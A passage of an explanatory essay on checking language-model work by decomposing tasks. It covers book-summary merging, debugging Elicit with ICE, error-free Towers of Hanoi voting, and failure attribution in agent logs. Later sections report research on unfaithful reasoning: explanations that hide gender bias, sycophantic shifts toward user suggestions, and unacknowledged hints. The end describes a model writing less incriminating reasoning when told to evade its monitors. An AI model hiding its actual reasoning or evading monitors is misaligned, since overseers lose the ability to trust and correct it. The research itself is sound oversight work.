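The summaries lose less relevant information when the model is given a question in advance. In an informal test on 100 NarrativeQA questions, the researchers reran the tree for each question and told the model at every node to answer it or keep relevant information. The final summaries contained a clear answer to 29 of the questions, compared with 10 for ordinary summaries. This required a full run of the tree for every question, and someone had to think of the question beforehand.

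### Merging summaries or reading the whole book

Many books that were far too long for GPT-3 now fit into a single prompt. The closest recent comparison of single-pass summarising with merging is by Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*. They used Llama 3.1, a 2024 family of models that accept up to 128,000 tokens, to summarise 194 novels averaging about 133,000 tokens. The single-pass method gave the model as much of the novel as would fit. The merging methods worked from pieces of 8,000 tokens, and two of them also passed sentences from the novel to later merging steps, either alongside the summaries or in place of them.

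The results for the 70-billion-parameter model include two automatic measures. AlignScore estimates how well the source text supports a summary, and PRISMA measures how far its facts agree with those in an expert's summary. The last column shows the share of claims that were correct in a manual check of one novel:

| Method | AlignScore | PRISMA | Correct claims, one novel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 57.9 | 35.2 | 60.0% |
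| Merging summaries | 57.8 | 42.2 | 59.1% |
| Merging summaries, with source sentences alongside | 58.5 | 45.6 | 72.7% |
| Merging source sentences only | 59.7 | 23.5 | 48.8% |

Plain merging and a single pass were about equally faithful to the text. With the 8-billion-parameter model, a single pass scored higher on AlignScore (60.7 against 55.8). Merging agreed more closely with the experts' summaries, but it had an advantage in this comparison because the single-pass method cut off the end of any novel that was too long. In the manual check, more of the merged summary's claims contradicted the book (27.3 per cent against 20.0), but fewer had no basis in it (13.6 against 20.0).

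Carrying source sentences alongside the summaries gave the best result in the manual check, but the check covered only one novel, which is very little evidence. These sentences give the model some of the original wording to check a summary against, and a reviewer could use them too. A clue that is in neither the summary nor the chosen sentences is still lost.

A model that can read a whole book in one pass does not necessarily use the text well. In *Large Language Models and Book Summarization*, Fu, Conde and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to summarise 25 classics, once from the full text and once from memory. The summaries from the full text were usually more complete, but for some books, including *Ulysses* and *The Count of Monte Cristo*, the summaries from memory were often rated more complete. The same two models acted as judges, and they rated completeness, not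 accuracy. The study shows a weakness of single-pass reading, but it did not test whether summarising a book in parts and merging the results would work better.

Most books now fit in a model's context window, which removes the original technical reason for dividing them. Merging summaries of parts is still useful when a text is longer than a model can read, and *BookAsSumQA* (2025) uses it for this. Dividing a book also still helps with supervision, because a single-pass summary comes with no intermediate summaries to help a person check it. Ou and Lapata cite a cost of $200 to $250 a book for checking summaries by hand, with ten hours of work on top of the reading.

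One alternative is to write the summary in a single pass and divide only the checking. *LongNovel* (2026), a collection of summaries for testing how well models detect errors, includes such a method. The method matches each short piece of a summary to a passage of the novel and accepts the summary only if every piece passes, much like Ought's weakest-link rule. It could catch an invented event, but it might still accept the claim about the car crash if it matched that claim to the page where Harry's aunt tells the lie.

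## Finding the faulty step in programs built from language-model calls

A reader who finds a false sentence in the summary of a book can trace it down the tree by hand. Developers have a further reason to search this way, because they can repair the step they find. In January 2023, Ought published a procedure for finding faulty steps in programs that make many calls to a language model. Two experiments from 2025 suggest how much such a search depends on the task. In one, a small model made more than a million correct moves in a row in a puzzle. In the other, automatic methods searched the logs of cooperating AI agents for the decisive mistake, and the best method identified the right step about one time in seven.

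### Debugging a program that reads medical papers

Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023), in *Iterated Decomposition*, describe how they improved parts of Elicit, Ought's research assistant, which answers questions about academic papers. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Write a simple program that divides the task into subtasks for a language model.
2. Run the program on test cases with known correct answers.
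3. Score the results.
4. For each failure, inspect what went into and came out of every subtask, and find where the error arose.
5. Improve that subtask, for example by dividing it further or rewriting its instructions, and return to step 2.

For the fourth step, Ought built the Interactive Composition Explorer, or ICE. While a program runs, ICE records each function call with its inputs, outputs and any intermediate values the developer has marked. The developer can browse the calls as a tree, sort and filter them in a table, or open a single call to see its source code and the exact text the model received. ICE can handle runs with thousands of model calls.

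The first task was to decide whether a medical trial used a placebo and, if so, to say what it was. Elicit's existing program had two subtasks. A ranking model selected the most relevant paragraph of the paper, and a language model, text-davinci-002, answered the question from that paragraph alone.

One of the papers reported a trial of vitamin C for patients with sepsis and severe respiratory failure. The program failed to recognise that the trial had a placebo. The trace shows that the ranking model had selected a paragraph reporting no significant difference between the vitamin C and placebo groups in 43 of 46 secondary outcomes. It had not selected the passage that described the placebo as an infusion of 5 per cent dextrose in water.

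Two steps went wrong. The ranking step selected the wrong passage, so the program could not have identified the placebo. But that passage mentions a placebo group, so the language model should at least have answered that there was a placebo. A better ranking would probably have corrected both answers, whereas a better reading of the selected passage would have corrected only the answer about whether there was a placebo.

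The baseline misclassified 14 trials, all of which had used a placebo. In ten cases the selected paragraph contained no evidence of a placebo, and in the other four it mentioned the placebo without fully describing it. Reppert and colleagues therefore concentrated on how paragraphs were selected. Their new program asked about every paragraph separately and combined the answers. To describe the placebo, it ranked the paragraphs again and answered from several of the best.

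### One fault behind another

A second task concerned adherence, meaning how many participants followed their assigned treatment. To test their diagnosis, the developers bypassed the subtask of finding relevant paragraphs and gave the language model the ones people had marked as relevant. Accuracy rose from 53 to 77 per cent. The remaining errors must have arisen when the model read these paragraphs. In one case, it reported that compliance in a nursing-home study was good but left out the daily intake of about 400 calories.

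The baseline had got 64 of its 135 answers wrong. In 51 of them it had said that the paper did not mention adherence when it did, and each time the ranking model had missed the relevant paragraph. If the 77 per cent refers to the same 135 answers, perfect selection added only about 33 correct answers. In that case, the model would have misread the right paragraph in some of the 51, and a developer could see this second fault only after fixing the selection.

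The best program reduced the errors to 40. It missed existing information in 18 cases, down from 51, but reported adherence information that was not in the paper in 12 cases, up from 6. After finding the faulty subtask, the developers still did not know how to repair it. They tried an extra step that reread the selected paragraphs together and discarded the irrelevant ones. This raised accuracy from 55 to 60 per cent on a related question but lowered it from 61 to 54 per cent on adherence.

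Traces can also reveal faults that don't change the final answer. In the placebo task, the final program had a second line of reasoning that listed the trial's groups, looked for one that resembled a placebo group, and checked whether participants could tell which group they were in. In a trial of the antibiotic azithromycin, the placebo came in an identical bottle, yet the model answered that participants could tell. This line of reasoning therefore returned "unclear", and the final answer was right only because the separate check of each paragraph had found the placebo. Reppert and colleagues saw the same pattern throughout the traces, so the part of the program that most resembled a careful reader's reasoning had contributed almost nothing.

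### What the developers already knew

These are the results on test cases that the developers had not used for debugging:

| Question | Test cases | Elicit's original method | Best program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the trial use a placebo? | 48 | 71% | 98% |
| What was the placebo? | 20 | 25% | 65% |
| Which experiments does the paper report? | 50 | 40% | 70% |
| Which groups did each experiment compare? | 50 | 55% | 86% |
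| How well did participants adhere to the treatment? | 135 | 53% | 70% |
| Varied questions about language-processing papers (QASPER) | 100 | 38% | 69% |

The new program described placebos correctly in 13 of 20 trials, up from five. With so few trials, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 41 to 85 per cent. The QASPER result is useful evidence because the developers designed the winning method for medical trials and then applied it to another field, changing only the worked examples in the prompt.

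Simpler methods were better at telling whether there was a placebo than at identifying it. Putting as much of the paper as would fit into a single prompt gave 69 per cent accuracy on the first question and 30 per cent on the second. A search for words such as "placebo" and "open-label" scored 94 per cent on the first, nearly as good as the new program, but only 10 per cent on the second. Current models can read a whole paper at once and would probably need less help selecting the relevant text, so the accuracy figures are mainly of historical interest, but the debugging procedure does not depend on the limits of a 2022 model.

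This method depends on having correct answers, which Reppert and colleagues say they always had. For the medical questions, two paid workers each wrote an answer, and a trusted Ought worker produced the final version, usually after substantial changes. The team sometimes found and corrected mistakes in these reference answers during testing, so an apparent program failure could turn out to be a mistake in the reference answer.

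A developer who knows that the placebo was dextrose can search the vitamin C paper for that word, find the passage, and see that the program never selected it. Someone who has only the program's answer and the paragraph it was based on would have to read the rest of the paper to discover that the program missed the passage. The accuracy figures measure the repaired programs, so they do not show how often a developer who read a trace correctly identified the fault.

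### A million moves without a mistake

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, from Cognizant AI Lab, describes a system that tries to stop errors as they happen, so nobody has to trace them afterwards. The task is the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes $2^{20} - 1 = 1{,}048{,}575$ moves. Leading models that wrote out the whole solution had managed five or six disks, which need at most 63 moves.

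The researchers used a separate subtask for each move. A call to GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, received the rules, the previous move and the current position. It returned one move and the resulting position, which the system passed to the next call. Every prompt also contained the strategy:

- If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, move that disk one peg clockwise.
- If it did, make the only legal move that does not involve the smallest disk.

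The model therefore never had to work out how to solve the puzzle. The researchers did this to separate the ability to carry out a plan from the ability to think of one.

For each move, the system collected answers until one of them was three votes ahead of every other. It discarded any answer that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, including any whose list of disks did not contain each number from 1 to 20 exactly once. The system completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error. This took more than 3.1 million calls, since every move needed at least three. Larger reasoning models were not much more reliable on a single move, and the researchers estimate that using GPT-4.1-mini instead of the other proprietary models saved thousands of dollars.

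### Why a few votes are enough

Suppose there are only two possible answers to each step, that each vote is right with probability $p$, and that votes are independent. Voting stops when one answer is $k$ votes ahead. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the wrong answer winning. If every right vote in it becomes wrong and every wrong vote right, the new sequence ends with the right answer winning. It has $k$ more right votes and $k$ fewer wrong ones than the original, so it is $\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^k$ times as likely. The same ratio applies to every such pair of sequences, so

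$$P(\text{right answer wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}.$$

A model that is right 99 per cent of the time has almost no chance of making a million correct moves unaided. The formula gives these results for such a model:

| Lead required | Chance that a step goes wrong | Chance that a million steps all go right | Average votes per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | Almost 0% | 1.00 |
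| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | Almost 0% | 2.04 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 36% | 3.06 |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% | 4.08 |

Increasing the lead from three to four takes about a third more model calls and raises the chance of complete success from 36 to 99 per cent. In the experiment, GPT-4.1-mini made roughly one error in a thousand short answers. At that rate, the formula gives about a 99.9 per cent chance of complete success with a lead of three.

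Voting also costs less when each step is very small. If a single call had to make a hundred moves, two answers would agree only if all hundred moves matched. By the paper's cost formula, with 99 per cent accuracy per move, the whole task would then cost about 2.7 times as much as with one call per move. With a thousand moves per call, it would cost about 23,000 times as much.

### When the votes share an error

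The calculation assumes that the model is equally reliable on every step. Suppose instead that there is a single step on which it gives the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. With a lead of four, the right answer wins that step with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + (0.6/0.4)^4} \approx 0.16.$$

One such step reduces the chance of finishing a million steps correctly from 99 to about 16 per cent. As with Ought's judges, extra votes make the right answer less likely to win when most votes are wrong. If an answer needed a lead of ten votes to win, the right one would win the step less than 2 per cent of the time.

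The experiment came close to this kind of failure at step 10,241, which needed 18 votes. The prompt listed each peg's disks from bottom to top, and one peg held disks 14, 11, 10 and so on, up to disk 2 at the top. The correct move was to put disk 2 on disk 13. In some answers, the model mistook disk 14 for the top disk and moved disk 13 onto that peg, which the rules forbid. In the paper's two examples of this mistake, the model chose the same illegal move but wrote the new position differently, with disk 13 at opposite ends of the list. The vote counted these as different answers, which split the support for the mistake. The right answer won, and its lead kept growing with further samples.

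The researchers had looked for shared errors beforehand by running the model twice on 10,000 randomly chosen steps, and found no step that it got wrong both times. But the sample had only about a 1 per cent chance of including step 10,241.

Discarding suspicious answers gave some protection. Among answers longer than about 700 tokens, the error rate rose to around 10 per cent. In one of these, the model misidentified the top disk, which made the rules seem inconsistent, and it repeated the same reasoning until it reached the length limit. Badly formatted answers were also more likely to be wrong. When the researchers discarded them instead of repairing the format, the first two votes were both wrong on fewer steps. These warning signs are useful because they can be detected without knowing the right answer.

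If the run had failed, the first mistake would have been easy to find. At ten seconds a move, a person would need about 2,900 hours to check the solution, but a short program can work out the correct move at every step and compare it with the model's. The researchers argue that such narrow calls would also make AI systems easier to audit and control. They may be right, but most tasks have no rule that gives the correct answer to every step. The researchers also took a modest step towards a system that finds its own decomposition. In a preliminary test, they let the model divide multiplication problems itself and vote on both the divisions and the answers. With enough votes, it solved all the test problems with two five-digit numbers and about 95 per cent of those with six-digit numbers.

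### Mistakes in the logs of cooperating agents

AI agents often divide a task as they go. One agent may plan the work, another browse the web and a third write code, each responding to what the others have done. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model could read the log of a failed run and identify the agent and step responsible.

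The Who&When dataset contains 184 failures from 127 systems built from language-model calls. The systems tried to answer practical questions that often required web searches or calculations. Most were teams of agents that an algorithm assembled for a single question, and their logs were at most ten steps long. The other failures came from Magentic-One, a carefully designed team of agents whose logs were up to 130 steps long.

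The researchers define a *decisive error* as a mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. When a log contains several, they take the earliest. Read literally, the definition is too broad, because it includes the assumption that the agents also act correctly after the correction. A harmless early slip would then count as decisive, since correcting it would also remove the later mistake that caused the failure.

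In practice, three experts used their judgement, each taking a third of the logs. For each failure, they named one agent, one step and a reason, and marked any decision they were unsure of. They discussed the uncertain cases until all three agreed, then checked one another's work. They had instructions to choose the most serious mistake if several agents had made one, and to choose an agent even if none had made an obvious mistake. The work took about 84 hours in all, or 27 minutes a failure, and the experts were unsure of 15 to 30 per cent of their decisions.

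The researchers then gave the logs to GPT-4o, a 2024 model, in three ways. It read the whole log at once, or read one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake it saw, or repeatedly chose which half of the log contained the error. The table gives the average accuracy over both kinds of system, with and without the correct answer to the original question:

| Method | Right agent | Right step |
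|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| One step at a time | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |

Reading everything helped the model identify the agent, perhaps because it could compare what the different agents had done. But it named the right step less often than a random guess would. Even the best method for finding the step was only slightly better than chance. On the longest logs, the accuracy of all three methods was close to zero.

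On the Magentic-One logs, combining two methods raised accuracy at identifying the decisive step from 7.9 per cent, for reading one step at a time, to 12.3 per cent. The model first read the whole log to choose an agent, then examined only that agent's steps. This used nearly nine times as much text as reading the log once. An approximate answer may be enough for somebody who can search around the suggested step. On the same logs, reading the whole log once came within five steps of the decisive one 43 per cent of the time.

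The methods were more useful for finding patterns across many failures. All three correctly identified Magentic-One's web-browsing agent as the agent most often responsible. A developer could use this finding to decide which agent to improve first, even though many of the individual diagnoses were wrong. The finding would be little help to someone deciding whether to trust a particular answer.

### Better scores, and disagreement about the right answer

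Later work obtained better scores partly by giving the methods more information. The logs in Who&When record what each agent wrote but omit much of what it received. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, estimate that these omissions make at least 21 per cent of the failures in Who&When impossible to attribute reliably. For example, an agent's output can look the same whether it ignored an instruction or never received it.

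Chen and colleagues built a new dataset of 220 failures that includes every agent's inputs, the tools it used and the design of the whole system. Their best method, an agent that searched the record for what it needed, identified the responsible agent 65.9 per cent of the time and the right step 30.3 per cent. These figures are not directly comparable with those from Who&When, because both the failures and the methods differ. A fairer comparison is with the same method on the new records without the inputs and the description of the system, where it found the right step only about 17 per cent of the time.

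The researchers also tried changing a suspected step and re-running the system from there, much as Ought's developers had replaced a subtask with a perfect version. This raised accuracy in finding the faulty step to 33.3 per cent. The gain may be small partly because a language model can behave differently each time. If a system succeeds on one run in four without any change, a single successful re-run is weak evidence that the changed step caused the original failure.

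Some of the remaining difficulty is in deciding which step counts as faulty. Suppose a research agent invents a museum's opening date at step 4, a checking agent approves the date at step 6, and a third agent uses it in the final answer. Zhang and colleagues' definition places the decisive error at step 4, because that is the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. Chen and colleagues would choose step 6, because the checking agent could still have prevented the failure and was responsible for doing so. A method that named step 4 would be right on one benchmark and wrong on the other, although a developer might sensibly repair both agents.

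People who share a definition also disagree about which agent or step was at fault. Chen and colleagues' experts, working independently, reached an agreement score of 0.72 on agents and 0.64 on steps, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) addresses this ambiguity with a benchmark that keeps several expert views of each failure. A short list of plausible faults may be more useful to a supervisor than one confident answer.

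High scores can also be misleading if mistakes tend to occur at similar points in the logs, because a method could do well by always naming a typical position, without analysing what went wrong. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (October 2026) finds that position is the main source of such misleading results, so it reports how much a method improves on guessing from position alone.

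Another way to avoid disputed labels is to create failures whose cause is known. *StepFinder* (2026) uses a language model to rewrite failed runs with a different mistake at a chosen step, then trains a specialised model on the results. This provides many more examples than experts could label by hand. Whether it helps in practice depends on how closely the invented mistakes resemble the ones agents make.

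### Why some faults were easier to find

The medical program, the puzzle and the agent logs differ in ways that affect how easily somebody can find a fault:

| | Questions about papers | Towers of Hanoi | Agent logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who divided the task? | The developers, in advance | The researchers, in advance | Mostly the agents, during the run |
| Can somebody judge a step alone? | Often, with the paper at hand | Always, from the position and previous move | Often not |
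| Which correct answers were known? | The final answer | The answer to every step | The final answer, in half the tests |

A fixed program repeats the same subtasks in every run, so Ought's developers could see that selection had failed in 51 cases and repair it once for all of them. When agents choose their own steps, each log has a new structure that the reader must first understand. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Scaling of LLMs*, a survey of ways to use extra computation when a model answers, also note that a model that divides a task itself may leave out a necessary subtask. The log then has no step for the missing work, so a method that must name a faulty step can at best name the planning step where that work should have been assigned.

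The Hanoi moves are easy to judge because the prompt contains everything relevant to them. An agent's report that a web page does not give a price is harder to judge. Zhang and colleagues' experts had to visit the websites to find out whether the information was missing or the agent had overlooked it, because even a perfect record of what the agents wrote would not have settled the question. Ought's relay programmers had a related problem with the bug that remained after 41 turns.

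In Chen and colleagues' tests, knowing the correct final answer helped less than seeing the agents' inputs. Withholding the answer reduced accuracy at finding the faulty step from 30.3 to 26.1 per cent, whereas withholding the inputs reduced it to about 19 per cent. The answer made a larger difference on the short logs in Who&When. Reading one step at a time, GPT-4o found the faulty step 25.5 per cent of the time with the answer and 15.3 per cent without it, which is worse than guessing on logs of that length. A correct final answer shows that something went wrong and may suggest where to look. With the correct answer to every step, which only the puzzle provided, one can identify the first mistake directly.

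The three experiments do not isolate these influences. People diagnosed the faults in Ought's program, while language models diagnosed those in the agent logs. Stronger models might do better than the ones tested. The experts who labelled Who&When reached agreement, but took about half an hour per failure. The agents were also not trying to hide their mistakes.

Every run in both sets of agent logs had failed, and the methods took this as given even when they did not have the correct answer. Someone supervising work that nobody can independently verify would first have to find out whether there was a fault. In Who&When, the instructions for reading a whole log required the model to name an agent even if none had made an obvious mistake, so a model that followed them would have blamed an agent even when the run had succeeded.

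## Do the written subanswers determine the final answer?

Searching a trace for a faulty step makes sense only if the recorded steps produced the answer. A language model can write plausible steps but reach its answer in some other way.

*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from earlier research in which GPT-3.5 had to decide whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was better qualified to be a nurse. Over 100 trials, it chose the woman 74 per cent of the time. When the researchers swapped only the genders, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70 per cent of the time. Its explanations usually cited skills and age, and never gender. One credited the younger woman with problem-solving skills, another the older woman with life experience. Either explanation looks reasonable by itself, and only comparing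 the two versions shows that gender mattered.

A written step can also be misleading when nothing has biased the model. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) studied two-step questions, such as the birth year of a film's director. They translated the internal states of a small model, Llama 3 (3B), into words at each layer. When the model gave the Spanish for a word's opposite, the English opposite appeared partway through the layers. But when it correctly gave a director's birth year, there was usually no sign of the director. Such a model could still write "Martin Scorsese directed *Cape Fear*" above its answer, which is true, but the model might not have used that fact to reach the answer. This evidence is only suggestive, because the method can miss some internal representations.

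### Keeping the main question out of sight

A model that isn't given the main question has less opportunity to skew a subanswer towards a particular conclusion. Suppose a user asks whether the bands The Shins and Paramore formed in that order, and adds that Paramore probably came first. A model given the whole message might change a date to agree with the user. If the model is given only "When did The Shins form?", its input includes neither the other band nor the user's opinion. It answers 1996, a separate call answers 2004 for Paramore, and both dates are recorded before any call compares them.

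Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, tested this idea at Anthropic. They used a model with the same base as Claude 1.3 and compared three ways of prompting it:

- **Chain of thought.** The model writes step-by-step reasoning in a single response and then answers.
- **Decomposition in one context.** The model writes subquestions and answers them in turn, also in a single response, with the main question in view.
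- **Decomposition in separate contexts.** The model lists subquestions, some of which may depend on the answers to others. Separate calls answer the ones that are ready, each seeing only its own subquestion. The model puts those answers into the remaining subquestions and repeats the process until it has enough information. A final call receives the main question with all the subquestions and subanswers, and chooses an answer.

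Separate model calls can still share context. *Explicit v.s. Implicit Memory* (2025), a study of questions about personal information, includes the main question and the full list of subquestions in the prompt for each subquestion. A system built this way looks like a task tree, but a bias in the main question can affect the answer to every subquestion.

### Cutting, corrupting and biasing the reasoning

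Researchers can't compare a model's written reasoning with its true reasoning directly, so they change something and see whether the answer changes, as the engineer did with the cost of a bus in the night-bus example. Radhakrishnan and colleagues did this with multiple-choice questions on general knowledge, elementary science and common misconceptions, taking 300 questions from each of four collections.

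In the truncation test, the researchers cut the reasoning off after each step and asked the model for an answer. If the model already gave its eventual answer after the first step, the later steps probably had little effect on it. In the corruption test, the model rewrote one step to contain a mistake and continued the reasoning from there. The researchers then replaced the original reasoning with the corrupted version and asked for the answer again.

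They also ran two bias tests. In one, the user suggested a wrong answer. In the other, the correct choice in every worked example in the prompt was "A". The model mentioned neither influence in the reasoning the researchers read, so a fall in accuracy suggests that something outside the written steps affected the answer.

| | Chain of thought | Decomposition, one context | Decomposition, separate contexts |
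|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, no interference | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Sensitivity to truncation (higher is better) | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers that changed after corruption | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy change when the user suggested a wrong answer | −21.3 points | −29.1 points | −9.2 points |
| Accuracy change when every example's answer was "A" | −1.2 points | −2.8 points | +2.1 points |

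Separate contexts gave the best result on every test of faithfulness, although the researchers attributed the gain in the last row to noise. The two kinds of decomposition seem to help in different ways. Writing the reasoning as subquestions and subanswers accounts for most of the improvement under corruption, perhaps because it is clearer how each subanswer bears on the next step. But when the subquestions and subanswers shared one context, a user's suggestion influenced the answers more than it did with ordinary chain of thought, so the protection against suggestions must come from separating the contexts.

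Even the best figures don't guarantee that the written subanswers determine the final answer. Radhakrishnan and colleagues judged that over two-thirds of the corrupted samples contained errors that should almost certainly have changed the answer. With separate contexts, about one-third of answers changed. On that rough estimate, answers changed only about half as often as they should have.

The questions were also fairly easy for the model, which got 72.8 per cent right without written reasoning or worked examples. It often did not need the record, and might depend on it more for problems it could not solve directly. The study covered only one model.

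### What the separation costs

Decomposition in separate contexts lowered accuracy by 4.2 percentage points compared with chain of thought. With worked examples but no written reasoning, the model scored 79.7 per cent. Chain of thought raised that score by 6.3 points and separate contexts raised it by 2.1, about a third as much. Decomposition in one context scored only 0.4 points below chain of thought, but it left the model open to the user's suggestions.

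Some of the loss came from subquestions that could not be answered without seeing the main question. The model would get no useful answer and sometimes repeat the subquestion uncorrected. Radhakrishnan and colleagues did not know whether training a model to decompose questions would remove the trade-off.

Another of their tests shows how lost information can look like better reasoning. Users described their views and then asked about philosophy, politics or language technology. A model that ignored those views would disagree with the user half the time. The tested model disagreed in 4.7 per cent of cases with chain of thought and 14.7 per cent with separate contexts. The researchers did not count the increase as a gain in faithfulness. The model's answers were openly tailored to the user's views, and with separate contexts they matched less often, probably because the subquestions left out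 what the user had said.

### Choosing the subquestions

The call that divides the question receives all of it, including anything that might bias the result. In the nursing example, a model biased towards the woman could generate a question about whether experience matters in nursing when she is the older candidate, and one about whether problem-solving matters when she is the younger. Separate calls could answer both questions honestly without receiving either candidate's gender. The bias would be in the choice of question, so a reviewer who checked only the answers would miss it.

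Subquestions can be poorly chosen without any bias, as with the gardening subtasks that GPT-5-mini wrote for a conversation with a deceptive tutor. Xu and colleagues found a different omission in the same experiment. For some logic puzzles, the model translated each person's statement into formal logic with full confidence, but included no subtask for working out which statements could be true together. The final call did that work, so the trace contained the translations but not the reasoning that determined the answer.

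Luo and colleagues tested separate contexts on three newer models, using 100 questions designed to bring out social biases. They altered each element of a question, such as a person's age, measured how much the answers shifted, and compared this with how often the explanations named that element as an influence. A correlation of 1 would mean that the elements with the most influence were also the ones named most often.

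| Model | Ordinary prompting | Separate contexts | Removal, then separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.80 |

The gains from separate contexts are small, and the uncertainty ranges overlap. For Qwen3.5-27B, separate contexts also did not reduce the number of elements that had a strong influence but got little credit. This fits the researchers' point that the model sees the full question when it chooses its subquestions.

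Their own method, removal, deals with this more directly. A second model deletes from the question everything the first explanation did not cite as affecting the answer, and the original model answers the shortened question from scratch. If the explanation never mentioned gender, the original model can no longer use that information. On Qwen3.5-27B, this halved the number of hidden influences from 12 to 6. It worked less well on Qwen3.5-9B, which cited different factors each time it answered the same question. Removal also does not correct an explanation that cites a factor the model did not use.

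### The compositionality gap

The final call needs its own check because it sees the main question and can answer it without using the subanswers. When a user suggested a wrong answer, accuracy with separate contexts still fell by 9.2 points. The suggestion could have affected the choice of subquestions, the final call or both, and the experiment does not distinguish between these possibilities.

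Combining can also fail without any bias. The *compositionality gap* is the share of questions that a model gets wrong among those whose subquestions it can all answer correctly. If a model can answer every part of $N$ questions, and also answers $M$ of those questions correctly as a whole, then

$$\text{gap} = 1 - \frac{M}{N}.$$

Press and colleagues introduced the term in 2022 and found a gap of about 40 per cent in the GPT-3 family. Khandelwal and Pavlick repeated the measurement in 2025 on four kinds of two-link question, with 100 examples of each:

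| Model | Gap |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 (1B) | 72% |
| Llama 3 (405B) | 39% |
| GPT-4o | 49% |
| o4-mini, which reasons before answering | 18% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41% |
| DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering | 31% |

Larger models had smaller gaps, except that the Llama model with 405 billion parameters did no better than the one with 70 billion. Models that reasoned before answering also had smaller gaps than comparable models that did not. The gap was 31 points smaller for o4-mini than for GPT-4o, but only 10 points smaller for DeepSeek-R1 than for DeepSeek-V3, and neither reasoning model closed it completely. Some of the gap may come from unreliable knowledge rather than a failure to combine subanswers. *Composition Collapse* (2026) points out that a model may answer a subquestion correctly once and still fail to recall the fact reliably in a longer chain.

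These figures are only indirect evidence about the final call in a task tree, because the models had to answer the whole question without seeing the subanswers. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested models with the subanswers supplied. A stronger model wrote a list of intermediate steps for each of 354 mathematics problems. Six other models tried each step alone and then the whole problem, first without help, then with the list of steps, and finally with the correct answers to those steps as well. They had eight attempts at each step and at each version of the whole problem. On 33 to 48 per cent of the problems, depending on the model, a model solved every step alone at least once but never solved the whole problem, even when given the correct answers to the steps.

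This range overstates how often models fail to combine what they know. The researchers had picked problems that one small model could solve only in parts, and some lists omitted a step needed to connect the others. Removing suspected grading errors lowered the range to 24–37 per cent. Some failures were still clear. On one problem, Qwen3-8B solved both steps in all eight attempts, but failed the whole problem all eight times when given both answers. Another model, gpt-oss-20b, solved it six times out of eight with the same help.

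The researchers also paired the correct list of steps with wrong answers, taken from unrelated problems. This comes close to a direct test of whether the subanswers determine the result. The table shows how many problems a model solved with each kind of help. The model was a specially trained 8-billion-parameter one for the main set and Qwen3-8B for the other two:

| What the model received | Main set (354 problems) | MATH500 (35) | AIME 2024/25 (38) |
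|---|---|---|---|
| The problem alone | 96 | 3 | 2 |
| List of steps | 123 | 15 | 17 |
| List of steps with correct answers | 140 | 15 | 15 |
| List of steps with wrong answers | 119 | 13 | 14 |

On the main set, the model solved only four fewer problems when given wrong subanswers than when given none. It must often have ignored the numbers it received and worked out its own. This helps accuracy, but a reviewer who assumed that the final answer depended on the supplied numbers would be mistaken. Subanswers from unrelated problems may be easy to recognise as wrong, and a subtler error might have more influence.

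For a question about two bands, a person can check the combining step by comparing two dates. For harder questions, a reviewer could change one subanswer and run the final call again to see whether the model used that subanswer. The reviewer could also test whether the subanswers support the conclusion by giving them to somebody who has not seen the user's opinion and asking what follows from them.

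### How reliable written reasoning is now

Newer models still leave influences out of their explanations. Luo and colleagues added hints to 2,000 multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that the user liked one of the options. When the hint changed the model's answer to the suggested one, Qwen3.5-9B credited the hint in about 23 per cent of cases and Gemma-4-12B in 12 per cent, after a correction for chance. Both models are small, but Luo and colleagues also cite a 2025 Anthropic study that found the same tendency in the leading reasoning models of the time.

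*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) reports that models tend to be less certain of answers that depart from their written reasoning, so low confidence may be a warning sign. The link weakens for steps further from the answer, which makes low confidence more useful for choosing which final answers to examine than for finding a misleading step early in the chain.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September, reports a decline in monitorability, meaning how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour by reading a model's reasoning. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information. The evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors. Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol in OpenAI's other evaluations,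 but OpenAI still concludes that auditors need techniques beyond reading the chain of thought.

According to Fortune (2026), Astra uses looped Transformers, a design in which information passes through the same layers repeatedly. Some experts feared that other companies would take the technique further, until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning steps at all. They did not necessarily think that it had made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor.

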